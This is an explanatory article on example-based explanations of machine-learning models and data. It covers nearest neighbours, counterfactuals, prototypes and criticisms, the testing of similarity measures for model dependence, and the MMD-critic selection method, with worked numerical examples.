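# Example-based explanations: using selected data instances to explain models and data

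## What it means to explain with examples

An example-based explanation answers a question about a machine-learning model or a dataset by showing a person a few chosen pieces of data. For instance, when a bank's model refuses a loan, the bank can show the applicant three earlier customers in a similar position and how their loans turned out. Most explanations of models take some other form. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) looked for forms that people without technical training can follow, and sorted most of what it found into explanations by features, examples and rules.

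An *instance* is one item of data, such as an image, a text or a row of a table. A *feature* is one measured property of an instance, such as an applicant's age or the brightness of a pixel. A *model* is a procedure that takes an instance and returns an output, such as a label or a probability. Developers fit it to a *training set*, a collection of instances whose correct outputs they usually already know. The training set is a sample from a wider source, and the *data distribution* describes which instances are common, rare or absent in that source. A neural network internally represents each instance as a list of numbers, called its *embedding*, and instances that the network treats alike tend to have embeddings that are close together.

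In his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar calls a method example-based if it selects particular instances of a dataset to explain either how a model behaves or how the data is distributed. *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim more narrowly, as establishing causal links between training data and model behaviour. This narrower definition would exclude a handful of typical customers chosen to give a new analyst a feel for a bank's records. Molnar's definition is more useful here because people who work with data ask questions about both models and data.

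### Reasoning from past cases

Molnar also describes the reasoning behind these explanations: B resembles A, and A led to Y, so we expect B to lead to Y too. Hüllermeier's *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* starts from this pattern and applies it to a model that sorts instances into two classes. If A belongs to the positive class and B is similar to A, then B is probably positive too. Molnar's wording has A "causing" Y, which is a stronger claim than the data can support. Hüllermeier reads the "causes" simply as predictions.

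The pattern works only if A and B are alike in the ways that are relevant to Y. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) makes this point in passing, using the example of a physician who remembers a patient from two weeks ago and reuses that patient's diagnosis. The paper assumes that important symptoms prompted the memory, and not the patient's hair colour. The physician can know which it was, but someone who receives an example-based explanation usually can't, and this causes much of the difficulty with these explanations.

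Case-based reasoning is a way of solving problems by computer that goes back to Roger Schank's work on memory in the early 1980s. The first such system, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS at Yale, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state. Aamodt and Plaza's article describes case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps. The system retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution for the new problem, revises that solution after a test, and retains the useful parts of the experience for next time. In one of their examples, a financial consultant recommends refusing a loan after remembering a company in similar trouble.

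Example-based explanation uses only the first half of the case-based reasoning cycle. *Position* (Dodge, 2022), which argues against explaining by similar cases at all, counts both retrieval and reuse as part of the explanation process. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes the explanation as generally just what the retrieval step returns. Case-based reasoning uses the retrieved case to produce the answer, whereas in example-based explanation the case is usually retrieved after another model has produced the answer.

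### One refusal, explained two ways

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data-protection law, includes a credit application that a model declined. The decision is explained with SHAP, a *feature attribution* method. Such methods score each feature of an input for its contribution to the output. In SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output. The average score for "good credit" was 0.70. This applicant's features lowered it to 0.32, and the model declined the application because "bad credit" scored higher, at 0.68.

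Suppose that four features account for the whole gap (the split is made up, and so are the customers further down):

0.70 − 0.20 (existing debts) − 0.12 (income) − 0.10 (account balance) + 0.04 (years in job) = 0.32

An explanation of the same refusal by past applicants would look more like this:

| | Income | Existing debts | Account balance | Years in job | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
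| Applicant | $31,000 | $9,500 | $1,200 | 6 | refused |
| Customer A | $30,000 | $9,000 | $1,500 | 5 | defaulted |
| Customer B | $33,000 | $10,500 | $900 | 7 | defaulted |
| Customer C | $32,000 | $8,500 | $2,000 | 6 | repaid |

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built both kinds of explanation for the same loan requests. For the examples, they put the features on a common scale, selected the three training instances closest to the request, and highlighted the values that differed from the applicant's.

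An applicant who gets the scores knows that her debts counted most against her, but not whether the bank has dealt with anyone like her or how those people fared. The scores can also be hard to interpret. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews about automated decisions in which one participant agreed that existing debts were relevant to a loan refusal but could not see why they had earned a "minus 7". And because a single score per feature merges effects that depend on one another, the list would not show that debts weigh heavily only at low incomes, if that were the case.

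An applicant who is shown similar customers sees each one's actual combination of debt and income. But she has to work out for herself which columns in the table mattered, which is hard because these customers resemble her in all four. Poché and colleagues illustrate the problem with two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the objects are being compared by colour, while the model responds to their shape. Cau and Spano likewise note that examples usually do not show directly how a model arrives at its output.

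Researchers also judge by eye which shared features matter. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) retrieved the ten training images whose embeddings were closest to that of a cat picture. They noticed round faces, triangular ears and, in most of the ten, white fur around the mouth or chest, and took this as a sign that the network relies on facial structure. They may well be right, but pictures of cats share many properties, and ten examples are not enough to establish which ones the network used.

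Neighbours also don't show how close the decision was. Dodge complains that they leave out the *decision boundary*, the line in feature space where the output flips. A small difference between two customers can change the decision only near that line.

The last column of the table above records what customers actually did, whereas Cau and Spano showed the model's prediction for each neighbour. Unlike actual outcomes, predictions are evidence about the model rather than about borrowers, so three predicted refusals may only mean that the model made the same mistake three times.

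### When the examples are the whole computation

For one kind of model, the three customers are the full calculation. The *k-nearest-neighbours* method keeps the entire training set. Given a new instance, it finds the k closest stored instances and returns the average of their outcomes. Write 1 for a customer who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid. With k = 3 and outcomes of 1, 1 and 0, the predicted risk is

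(1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 0.67

Each neighbour has a weight of one third, and every other customer in the bank's records has a weight of zero. If customer C's outcome were changed to a default, the prediction would become 1, but changing the fourth-nearest customer's outcome would not change the prediction. Dong and colleagues call such a set of weights an *example attribution*, the counterpart of feature attribution. The prediction is the sum of the training labels, each multiplied by its weight.

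The list doesn't show how the bank chose to measure closeness. If it let raw dollar amounts far outweigh years in a job, three different customers might come out nearest, and the printed table wouldn't show why.

Most models, including linear models and neural networks, can make predictions without the training data. Developers use the data beforehand to set a collection of numbers, the model's parameters. The output for a new application then depends only on those parameters and the applicant's features. Anyone can still look up the three most similar past customers, but the model did not use them as comparisons, and its prediction may not agree with their outcomes.

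Dodge mainly argues that showing similar instances is sound, meaning that everything it conveys about the model is true, for k-nearest neighbours and little else. Dodge cites an earlier study with colleagues on a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Its explanations reported how many people in the training set had exactly the same features as the defendant, and what share of them had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of these matching people had the label the model predicted, so the explanation undercut the prediction it was meant to support. The model was not necessarily wrong about those defendants, because it had fitted a trend across the whole dataset and a few matching people make a small sample.

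Random forests are a middle case. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sends an instance through a series of questions to an end point, called a leaf, and predicts the average outcome of the training instances in that leaf. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (Boström, 2023) builds on an earlier result that the forest's prediction is exactly a weighted sum of training labels. In each tree, the training instances in the leaf split a weight of 1 equally (an instance drawn twice for that tree gets a double share), and the forest averages these weights over its trees. If a forest has two trees, and a past customer is one of two in the applicant's leaf in one tree and one of four in the other, that customer's weight is (1/2 + 1/4) / 2 = 3/8.

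Here too, the model computes its prediction from the examples, but there can be too many for a person to read. On a dataset of 4,200 chemical compounds, Boström found that forests of 100 trees used an average of about 54 training compounds per prediction when the target was a number, and about 566 when it was a yes or no. Boström therefore changes the model so that it keeps only the compounds with the largest weights, rescales those weights to sum to 1, and predicts from them alone. The short list then exactly explains the altered forest's prediction, but not the original's. The weights also can't be calculated the same way for every model made of trees. *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (2023) lists the correct weights as an unsolved problem for classifiers that use gradient boosting, a method in which each new tree corrects the errors of the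 trees before it.

Neural networks can be designed to have the property. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes a network whose prediction is a weighted average over training instances. Dong and colleagues apply k-nearest neighbours to the embeddings of an ordinary trained image network. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was comparable to the original network's when the embeddings came from layer 16 or 19, and dropped significantly at layer 15. In both designs, the examples fully account for the final averaging, but they don't explain why the embedding places those instances close to the input.

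### The kinds of example

A similar instance suits some questions and is useless for others. The literature has names for several further kinds.

| Kind | What the person sees | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar example | A stored instance close to the input | What does this input resemble? |
| Counterfactual example | A close instance on which the model gives a different output | What small difference would have changed the output? |
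| Semi-factual example | A distant instance on which the model still gives the same output | How much could differ without changing the output? |
| Influential example | A training instance whose removal would noticeably change the model or its output | Which training data did this output hang on? |
| Prototype | A real instance chosen, with others, to represent a dataset or a class | What is typical here? |
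| Criticism | A real instance from a region that the prototypes represent badly | What do the typical cases miss? |

Counterfactuals and semi-factuals correspond to the everyday "if only" and "even if". In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a model turns down a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and the counterfactual advice is to raise the balance to $14,000. She naturally assumes that the advice will still hold when she reapplies at 34, but with a complex model it may not. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) gives a semi-factual example, in which a bank tells a customer who asked for $14,318 that it would have rejected her even if she had asked for $1,397.

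Neither statement refers to a real customer. Programs often generate such cases by altering the input, as Cau and Spano did for their counterfactuals. Poché and colleagues restrict their survey to "natural" examples, which come straight from the training data, because they consider a real instance plausible by definition. However, the nearest real customer with a different outcome may differ in six respects, while a generated one may differ in only one. The kinds of example also differ in how much they depend on the model. Prototypes usually come from the data alone, whereas finding a counterfactual requires running the model.

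### Whether a person can read an instance

Explaining with examples requires that a person can take in a single instance. This is easy with a photograph or a short text, but not with a table row of 1,000 columns. Printed beside three neighbours, such a row gives the reader 4,000 values and no indication of where to look. Aamodt and Plaza would probably not have called it a case, since they expected a typical case to have a rich description and explicitly excluded a bare list of feature values with a class attached.

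Even a small table takes effort to read. Cau and Spano used loan requests with eleven features each, so a participant shown a request and three neighbours had 44 values to look at. They expected this to tempt people to count the neighbours' outcomes without comparing the cases, so they highlighted the values that differed to reduce the effort.

An example's usefulness depends on the form in which the person sees it, which can differ from the form the model receives. Boström's forests mostly took each compound as a string of 1,024 zeros and ones. Nobody can read that, but a chemist can read a drawing of the molecule. Examples suit this sort of data better than feature scores do, because a score for position 613 of the string is meaningless to a reader, and a score for one pixel is hardly more useful. For a loan described by four named columns, feature scores are at least as easy to follow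 as examples. A very long row can sometimes be cut to a few columns that fit on a page, but the person who cuts it then decides for the reader which features matter.

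## When the explanation depends on the model and when it does not

Example-based explanations are often described as *model-agnostic*, and *Intent-Aware Example-Based Explainability* (Nematov, 2024) lists this among their advantages. The term can mean that a method works with any model, that it needs no model at all, or that its result is the same whatever the model. Anyone judging an explanation needs to know which meaning applies. If the bank would have shown the same three customers whatever model it used, those customers can't explain why this model refused the loan.

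### Three meanings of "model-agnostic"

LIME, a feature attribution method, is model-agnostic only in that it works with any model. To explain an output, it makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, whose coefficients are the feature scores. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP for arbitrary models, also runs the model on many altered inputs. In each one, it keeps some of the applicant's features, replaces the rest with other people's values, and calculates the scores from how the outputs change. Both methods need a model to query, and their scores would normally change if the bank switched to a different one.

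Prototypes can be model-agnostic in all three ways. Suppose an analyst picks a few typical customers from a bank's records, using only the data in those records. She can do this whatever kind of model the bank has, or before it has one, and she will get the same customers whichever model it adopts later.

A method that doesn't use a model gives the same result for every model. A method can also take the model as input and still return almost the same examples for very different models. Some ways of comparing a network's internal representations do this on some datasets.

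It can be hard to tell from a description whether a selection rule uses the model. Many rules pick prototypes separately for each class. If the classes are recorded outcomes, such as "repaid" and "defaulted", the rule uses only data. If the classes are the model's predictions, a different model would produce different groups of customers and probably different prototypes. The rule also uses the model if it compares the model's embeddings. If the embeddings come from a separate network, the selection depends on that network but not on the model the bank wants to explain.

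### What a data-only selection is evidence of

A selection rule that uses only data is a function S of the dataset D, and the examples it returns are S(D). The model f does not appear in that expression, so replacing f with another model g leaves the examples unchanged. (If the rule makes random choices, the examples may differ between runs, but the differences do not depend on the model.) The examples are equally probable under f and g, so they provide no evidence about which one the bank uses.

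Because the bank trained its model on D, D contains some information about the model. If nearly everyone with large debts defaulted in the bank's records, it is reasonable to guess that the model penalises debt. But that guess assumes the model fitted its data well, and it would be the same for every model trained on those records. The examples can't show whether this particular model learned what it should have, which is often why someone asked for an explanation.

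Suppose the data are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20, and a rule that uses only the data picks 1, 10 and 20 as prototypes, one from each cluster. One classifier outputs "yes" for values above 5, and another for values above 15. They disagree about 10 and 11, a third of the data, but the rule gives both the same prototypes.

Attaching the predictions to the prototypes separates these two classifiers, though not every pair:

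| Classifier | 1 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" above 5 | no | yes | yes |
| "Yes" above 9 | no | yes | yes |
| "Yes" above 15 | no | no | yes |

The classifiers with thresholds of 5 and 15 now give different predictions at 10. The choice of prototypes still doesn't depend on the model, so all the new information comes from the predictions. Thresholds of 5 and 9 remain indistinguishable, and showing the predictions for all six values would not help, because none of the data lies between 5 and 9. Distinguishing them would require running the classifiers on a new value, such as 7.

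Other pairs of classifiers differ on the data but agree on the prototypes. Thresholds of 1.5 and 5 give the same three predictions, although the two classifiers disagree about the value 2. The predictions "no, yes, yes" show only that the threshold is at least 1 and below 10, assuming the classifier has a single threshold. Real models can behave in far more complicated ways between prototypes, so a handful of labelled prototypes is a very small sample of their behaviour. The labels are still easy to collect, and a reader can learn something about the model from them that the prototypes alone don't show.

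### What each level of access allows

Poché and colleagues separate black-box methods from white-box methods, which need the model's weights or gradients. A *gradient* lists how much the model's error on an instance would change if each of its parameters changed slightly. For choosing examples, a finer division is useful:

| What the rule can use | Kinds of example this allows |
|---|---|
| Data only | Prototypes and criticisms; similar examples by raw features or shared words |
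| Model outputs | Counterfactual and semi-factual examples; similar examples with the same prediction; prototypes for each predicted class |
| Internals or gradients | Similar examples by embedding or by gradient; estimates of which training instances were influential |
| The training run | Influential examples, found by retraining without an instance or by following its effect during training |

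An outside auditor who can only send inputs to a bank's model and see its outputs has no embeddings or gradients to compare, so can't produce most of the explanations in the lower half of the table. Some methods combine sources. Poché and colleagues describe rules that compare raw features but weight each one by its importance to the trained network, and COLE, which computes a feature attribution for every instance and then retrieves the instances with the most similar attributions.

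An example chosen using the model's outputs may still reveal little about the model. For the value 11, the nearest of the six numbers with a different output is 2 when the threshold is 5 and 20 when it is 15, so this counterfactual does reflect the model. But a threshold of 9 also gives 2, because the search uses the classifier only to label the stored values "yes" or "no", and thresholds of 5 and 9 label them identically. A program that can run the classifier on any value could lower 11 step by step until the output flips, and would find 5 for one of these classifiers and 9 for the other.

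### Models built around examples

Some models, at the opposite extreme from data-only prototypes, make their predictions by comparing the input with examples they have learned. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the best known of these, ProtoPNet, on photographs of 200 bird species. The network turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. It stores ten prototypes per species, each a list of the same length. It measures the distance from each prototype to all 49 patches, converts these distances into similarity scores, and keeps the highest score for each prototype. The total for a species is a weighted sum of those highest scores.

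For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match with a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, and the best match with a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. At the beginning of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With only these two prototypes and these weights, the totals would be

clay-coloured sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23

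Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

The prototypes start as lists of numbers that don't correspond to any picture. Training adjusts them together with the rest of the network so that each photograph tends to have at least one patch near a prototype of its own species and none near those of other species. The next step replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that a person can look at it. The final stage readjusts the weights.

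These prototypes are small parts of images that the network learned to use for telling species apart. Unlike the typical customers in a bank's records, they need not be typical of anything. They are also part of the model, so changing one changes the predictions, and another training run could produce a different set. Chen and colleagues contrast these prototypes with explanations that people fit to a finished network, which in their view don't show how the network reaches its decisions.

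As with nearest-neighbour prediction from embeddings, ProtoPNet's examples explain the final sum but not why the network scores two patches as similar. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on models of this type and identifies this as one of several unsolved problems. In one example, a related model, ProtoTree, gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to patches that may look quite different to a person. Prototypes can also be patches of a photograph's background, because the network learned a bias in its training data.

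### Testing for dependence on the model

The design of most methods does not determine how strongly the examples depend on the model, so this has to be measured. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020; published at ICLR 2021) tested this for 14 measures that rank training instances by their relevance to an input.

Nine of the measures compare two lists of numbers by straight-line distance, the cosine of the angle between them, or their dot product, which also grows with the size of the numbers. Hanawa and colleagues applied each of these to the raw input, the network's last hidden layer (the embedding), and all hidden layers together. The other five measures compare gradients. Two instances have similar gradients if training on them would push the model's parameters in the same direction. One of the five is the influence function, which estimates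 the effect of removing a training instance.

The *model randomisation test*, which Adebayo and colleagues originally devised for feature attributions, compares a trained model with a copy whose parameters are random. For each input, the measure ranks all the training instances with each model. If the measure doesn't depend on the model, the two rankings are identical and their correlation is 1. A correlation near 0 counts as a pass. Hanawa and colleagues ran the test on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, drawing 500 test instances in each of ten repetitions.

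All five gradient measures passed, as did distance and cosine on the last hidden layer. The other seven measures failed. Three of them were bound to fail because they compare raw inputs and don't use the model. More surprisingly, the other four all used hidden layers. Hanawa and colleagues counted these four as failures because the correlations could exceed 0.7 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Vehicle, a tabular dataset, even though they were close to 0 elsewhere. The high correlations are probably partly due to a network with random parameters still preserving much of the structure of its input.

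Hanawa and colleagues added two tests of whether a person would find the examples plausible. The *identical class test* requires the top-ranked training instance to belong to the class the model predicted. An explanation such as "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" fails. For the *identical subclass test*, they randomly merged the original classes into two groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the top-ranked instance came from the same original class as the input. A frog, for example, would be a poor justification for labeling a cat as an animal, even though the label is correct.

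These are the average success rates for some of the measures:

| Measure | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, raw input | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
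| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, the only measure that did well on all three tests. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses gradient cosine largely because of these results.

The table also shows that an explanation can look sensible to its readers without containing any information about the model. On the subclass test, distance between raw inputs, which does not depend on the model, did about as well as distance in the last hidden layer and roughly twice as well as influence functions.

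### Why gradient cosine did well

The influence function and the gradient dot product kept selecting the same few training instances, whatever the input. A dot product grows with the size of the gradients, so an instance with a very large gradient can outrank a much better match. Taking the cosine removes the effect of size. Repeatedly selecting the same instances is a problem for anyone who wants similar examples, but less of one for estimating how removing a training instance would change the output, which is what influence functions are for. The instance whose removal would change the output most may well belong to another class, and the explanation should then include it.

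Hanawa and colleagues trace the rest of gradient cosine's success to labels. For a linear classifier, they show that the gradient cosine of two instances equals

cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the inputs, and r and r′ are the residuals, which are the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The input being explained has no known label, so the model's prediction serves as its label. cos(r, r′) can be negative only if the two labels differ, which pushes instances of other classes down the ranking.

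With two classes, the factor cos(r, r′) is exactly 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ, so the measure depends on the model only through its prediction for the input. Any two linear classifiers that make the same prediction therefore rank the training data identically, however different their parameters are, and two that disagree rank it in exactly opposite orders. Averaged over many inputs, these correlations of 1 and −1 can cancel to roughly 0, and the measure then passes the randomisation test even though it uses only the model's predictions. Gradients in deep networks don't simplify like this, but the case shows that an average correlation near 0 can hide rankings that are all either identical or reversed.

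It also suggests that the identical class test is too easy for any measure that uses labels. A rule that retrieved the nearest raw image among those with the predicted label would score a perfect 1. The subclass test is harder to pass this way. When Hanawa and colleagues used cos(r, r′) alone on it, the success rate was close to chance.

### Later tests

The tests have since become standard. quanda, a software toolkit for evaluating methods that trace outputs to training data, includes all three. In its randomisation test, a score closer to 0 is better.

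Gradient cosine's lead looks less secure on a larger problem. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) proposed fitting a simple classifier to a network's embeddings and reading off how much each training instance contributes to the classifier's output. In a 2025 follow-up, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, they reran the class and subclass tests on three image datasets. Their largest network was a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters, which they had trained on photographs of animals. Most methods scored below 0.2 on the class test with this network, and they do not name gradient cosine among the exceptions. They computed gradient cosine from compressed gradients to save memory, which may have lowered its score.

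The paper's own method, DualDA, scored a perfect 1 on that test, but its design nearly guarantees this. DualDA gives positive coefficients to training instances of the predicted class and negative ones to all others. Since the embeddings in this kind of network contain no negative numbers, an instance from another class can hardly rank first. On the subclass test, where the design gives no such advantage, no method scored above 0.8.

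Results for language models also differ from Hanawa and colleagues' ranking. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing language models' outputs to training data, found that comparing embeddings can beat comparing gradients, which takes more computation. In one of its detection tasks with Llama-3.2-1B, embeddings scored 0.759 and gradients 0.686. The benchmark tested usefulness for a task and didn't repeat the class tests, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding, but it does mean that gradient cosine isn't a safe default for every kind of model.

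Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A rule that shuffled the training set at random, using the model's parameters as the seed, would pass but explain nothing. *Playing the network backward* (2026) makes this point about feature attributions, reporting that several methods responded strongly to randomised parameters, "though this does not imply that they are faithful". Failing the test is much more informative, because it rules out the claim that the examples describe this model in particular.

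Replacing the prototypes in a prototype-based model with random ones is almost guaranteed to change its explanations, because the prototypes are parameters of the model. When *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) did this to an image classifier, the correlation between the old and new explanations fell from 1 to 0, and accuracy on birds fell from 92.0% to 1.5%. The paper's second check is more convincing. Across 5,794 test images, the contributions listed in the explanation added up to the model's score with an error of at most 0.000015.

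Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, asked how much the ranking of training documents depends on the information a method uses. They compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's own internal states, embeddings from two outside models, or word overlap between documents. To see whether one method could replace another, they tested how well its scores predicted which of two training documents the other would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time.

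Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only between methods that used the same source of information. Across sources, it exceeded 0.65 only when a word-overlap method was paired with one based on outside embeddings, and neither depends on the model being explained. Methods based on gradients and on the model's internal states, which do depend on it, agreed poorly with each other. Two rankings that depend on the model may therefore offer quite different examples for the same output, so saying that a ranking depends on the model does not fully describe it. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. That risk alone is reason to name an explanation's source of information.

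### Are data-only examples unfaithful?

Hanawa and colleagues call examples that don't depend on the model "fake explanations" that can mislead users, and they require any valid measure to be model-dependent. Nematov applies the same criticism to prototypes. Existing methods choose prototypes using the data and its true labels, so in Nematov's view the result is not faithful to the model. Nematov instead proposes linking each input to the training instances that explain the model's prediction for it, then choosing prototypes based on which inputs share those instances.

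The criticism is correct for any data-only prototype presented as an explanation of a model. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model does, but the prototypes 1, 10 and 20 are the same whether the model's threshold is 5 or 15.

But an analyst who shows typical loan customers to a new colleague is claiming only that these few customers represent the records, which anyone who has the records can check. In the six-number example, every value is within 1 of a prototype. If the rule had picked 1, 2 and 10 instead, the value 20 would be 10 away from the nearest prototype, and a reader could object that the selection misses part of the data. That objection concerns only the data, so no fact about a model could rebut it. Such prototypes can misrepresent the data, but it is a mistake to call them unfaithful to a model, because the analyst made no claim about one.

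Researchers often blur the two claims. Poché and colleagues say their survey covers methods that explain models and excludes those that explain datasets. Yet they include prototypes, even though they note that most methods select these without using the model. They also stress that a similarity measure must involve the model in order to explain it, and the same requirement seems to apply to prototypes.

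The caption matters as much as the selection rule. "Typical customers in our records" accurately describes data-only prototypes, and would remain accurate if the bank replaced its model. "How our model decides" would be false even for the current model. To present the same customers as information about the model, the bank would at least have to print the model's prediction beside each one and limit its claim to those customers.

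## Selecting prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) presented a method called MMD-critic in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. It chooses a few instances, such as a handful of a bank's customers, by measuring how well they represent the whole dataset. It first picks prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the dataset, then picks criticisms from the places where the two distributions still differ most. Kim and colleagues added criticisms because people tend to over-generalise from typical cases.

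### Measuring the mismatch

MMD-critic needs a *kernel*, a function that turns the closeness of two instances into a number. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ × distance²)

The kernel equals 1 for identical instances and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A larger constant γ makes it fall faster, so the kernel is narrower. With γ = 1, its value is 0.37 for two numbers that differ by 1, 0.018 for a difference of 2, and practically 0 for a difference of 8.

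The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, uses the kernel to compare two sets of instances. For n data points x and m prototypes z, its square is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Each sum runs over all pairs, including an instance paired with itself. The first term is the average closeness of the data points to one another, which stays fixed during the search because it doesn't depend on the prototypes. The middle term is twice the average closeness between data points and prototypes, and it rewards prototypes in crowded regions. The last term is the average closeness of the prototypes to one another. It penalises prototypes that duplicate each other, since a reader learns little more from two near-identical customers than from one. If the prototypes are the entire dataset, the three terms cancel and MMD² is 0.

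Geometrically, a kernel maps each instance to a point in a high-dimensional space, and MMD is the distance between the average point for the data and the average point for the prototypes. Because MMD compares only these averages, errors in different parts of the data can offset each other.

### A selection worked by hand

Finding the best set of prototypes would mean trying every combination, so MMD-critic uses a *greedy* search. It adds one prototype at a time, always the one that lowers MMD² the most.

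Take the six numbers 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20 again, with γ = 1. The fixed first term is 0.229. The value 1 has the highest average closeness to the data, 0.289, because it has a neighbour on each side. As the only prototype it gives

MMD² = 0.229 − 2 × 0.289 + 1 = 0.65

This table shows MMD² for every candidate at each step:

| Candidate | As first prototype | Added to 1 | Added to 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
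| 0 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 1 | **0.65** | | |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.77 | **0.21** | |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.27 | **0.11** |

In the second step, 10 and 11 tie, and the search selects 10. The value 0 is closer to the data on average than 10 is, but it scores lower at this step because it is too similar to 1, which is already a prototype. The third step selects 20.

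A low MMD² doesn't ensure that every region has a prototype. The set 0, 2 and 10 has exactly the same MMD² as 1, 10 and 20, although it leaves 20 at a distance of 10 from the nearest prototype. It gives the lowest cluster two of the three prototypes when that cluster holds half the data, which overstates the cluster's share by a sixth. Leaving out 20 understates that value's share by a sixth. The set 1, 10 and 20 makes the same two errors in the opposite direction, and MMD² penalises them equally. Anyone who needs a prototype in every region should also check how far each instance is from its nearest one.

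### What the greedy guarantee is worth

Kim and colleagues proved a guarantee for the greedy search, which Szabó (2017) derives step by step in slides on the paper. The proof uses a score, the fixed first term minus MMD², which is 0 when there are no prototypes. The score is monotone if adding a prototype never lowers it, and *submodular* if each addition helps less the more prototypes there already are. When both properties hold, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with that number of prototypes.

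The score has both properties if the kernel meets four conditions:

- No kernel value is negative.
- Every instance has the same positive closeness to itself, K.
- For each instance, its closeness to all the others adds up to less than K.
- No two different instances have a closeness above K / (n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

The last condition is very strict. For six instances, the limit on closeness is 1/273, or about 0.004, whereas neighbours in the worked example have a closeness of 0.37. For the 7,291 handwritten digits in a standard training set, the limit is about one in 390 billion. The guarantee therefore applies only where the choice of prototypes hardly matters, because a kernel that narrow makes practically all instances unrelated and gives every set of m prototypes nearly the same MMD².

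In the example, adding the first prototype also lowers the score, from 0 to −0.42, so the score is not monotone. Meeting the four conditions would not prevent this, because in any dataset of more than four instances they make the score with one prototype negative. The theorem can therefore hold only for sets that already contain a prototype.

Greedy search may still work well despite this. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the objective as "approximately submodular", which is a fairer summary. A more practical check is to compare the greedy choice with random sets of the same size. MMD² averages 0.15 over all sets of three from the six numbers, and it is 0.11 for the greedy choice.

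### Finding the criticisms

To find criticisms, MMD-critic calculates a *witness function*, which measures the mismatch at a single point:

witness(x) = average closeness of x to the data − average closeness of x to the prototypes

A positive value means the prototypes under-represent the data around x, and a negative value means they over-represent it. The method looks for instances other than the prototypes with a large value of either sign.

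Suppose the search had stopped at two prototypes, 1 and 10. The witness value at 20 is 0.167 − 0 = 0.17. At 0 and 2 it is 0.231 − 0.184 = 0.05, and at 11 it is slightly lower, so the criticism is 20.

If the method chose only the points with the largest witness values, several criticisms could come from the same region of the data. To prevent this, it adds the term log det K, where K is the matrix of kernel values among the chosen criticisms. For two criticisms with kernel value k between them, this term equals log(1 − k²), which is 0 if they are unrelated and falls without limit as they become identical.

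Jitkrittum (2017), in slides for a reading group, asked what would happen without this term. Suppose that, for the six numbers, the only prototype is 1 and the user wants two criticisms. The witness value is 0.228 at both 10 and 11, 0.167 at 20, and −0.137 at 0 and 2. Without the term, the criticisms would be the neighbours 10 and 11, with a total of 0.46. The term subtracts 0.15 from that total, leaving 0.31. It subtracts nothing from the total of 0.39 for 10 and 20, so they become the criticisms instead.

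Both of these criticisms become prototypes if the user asks for three prototypes instead of one. Whether an instance is a prototype or a criticism thus depends partly on how many prototypes the user requests. This evidence alone does not show that customer 20 is unusual, only that the chosen prototypes represent that customer badly.

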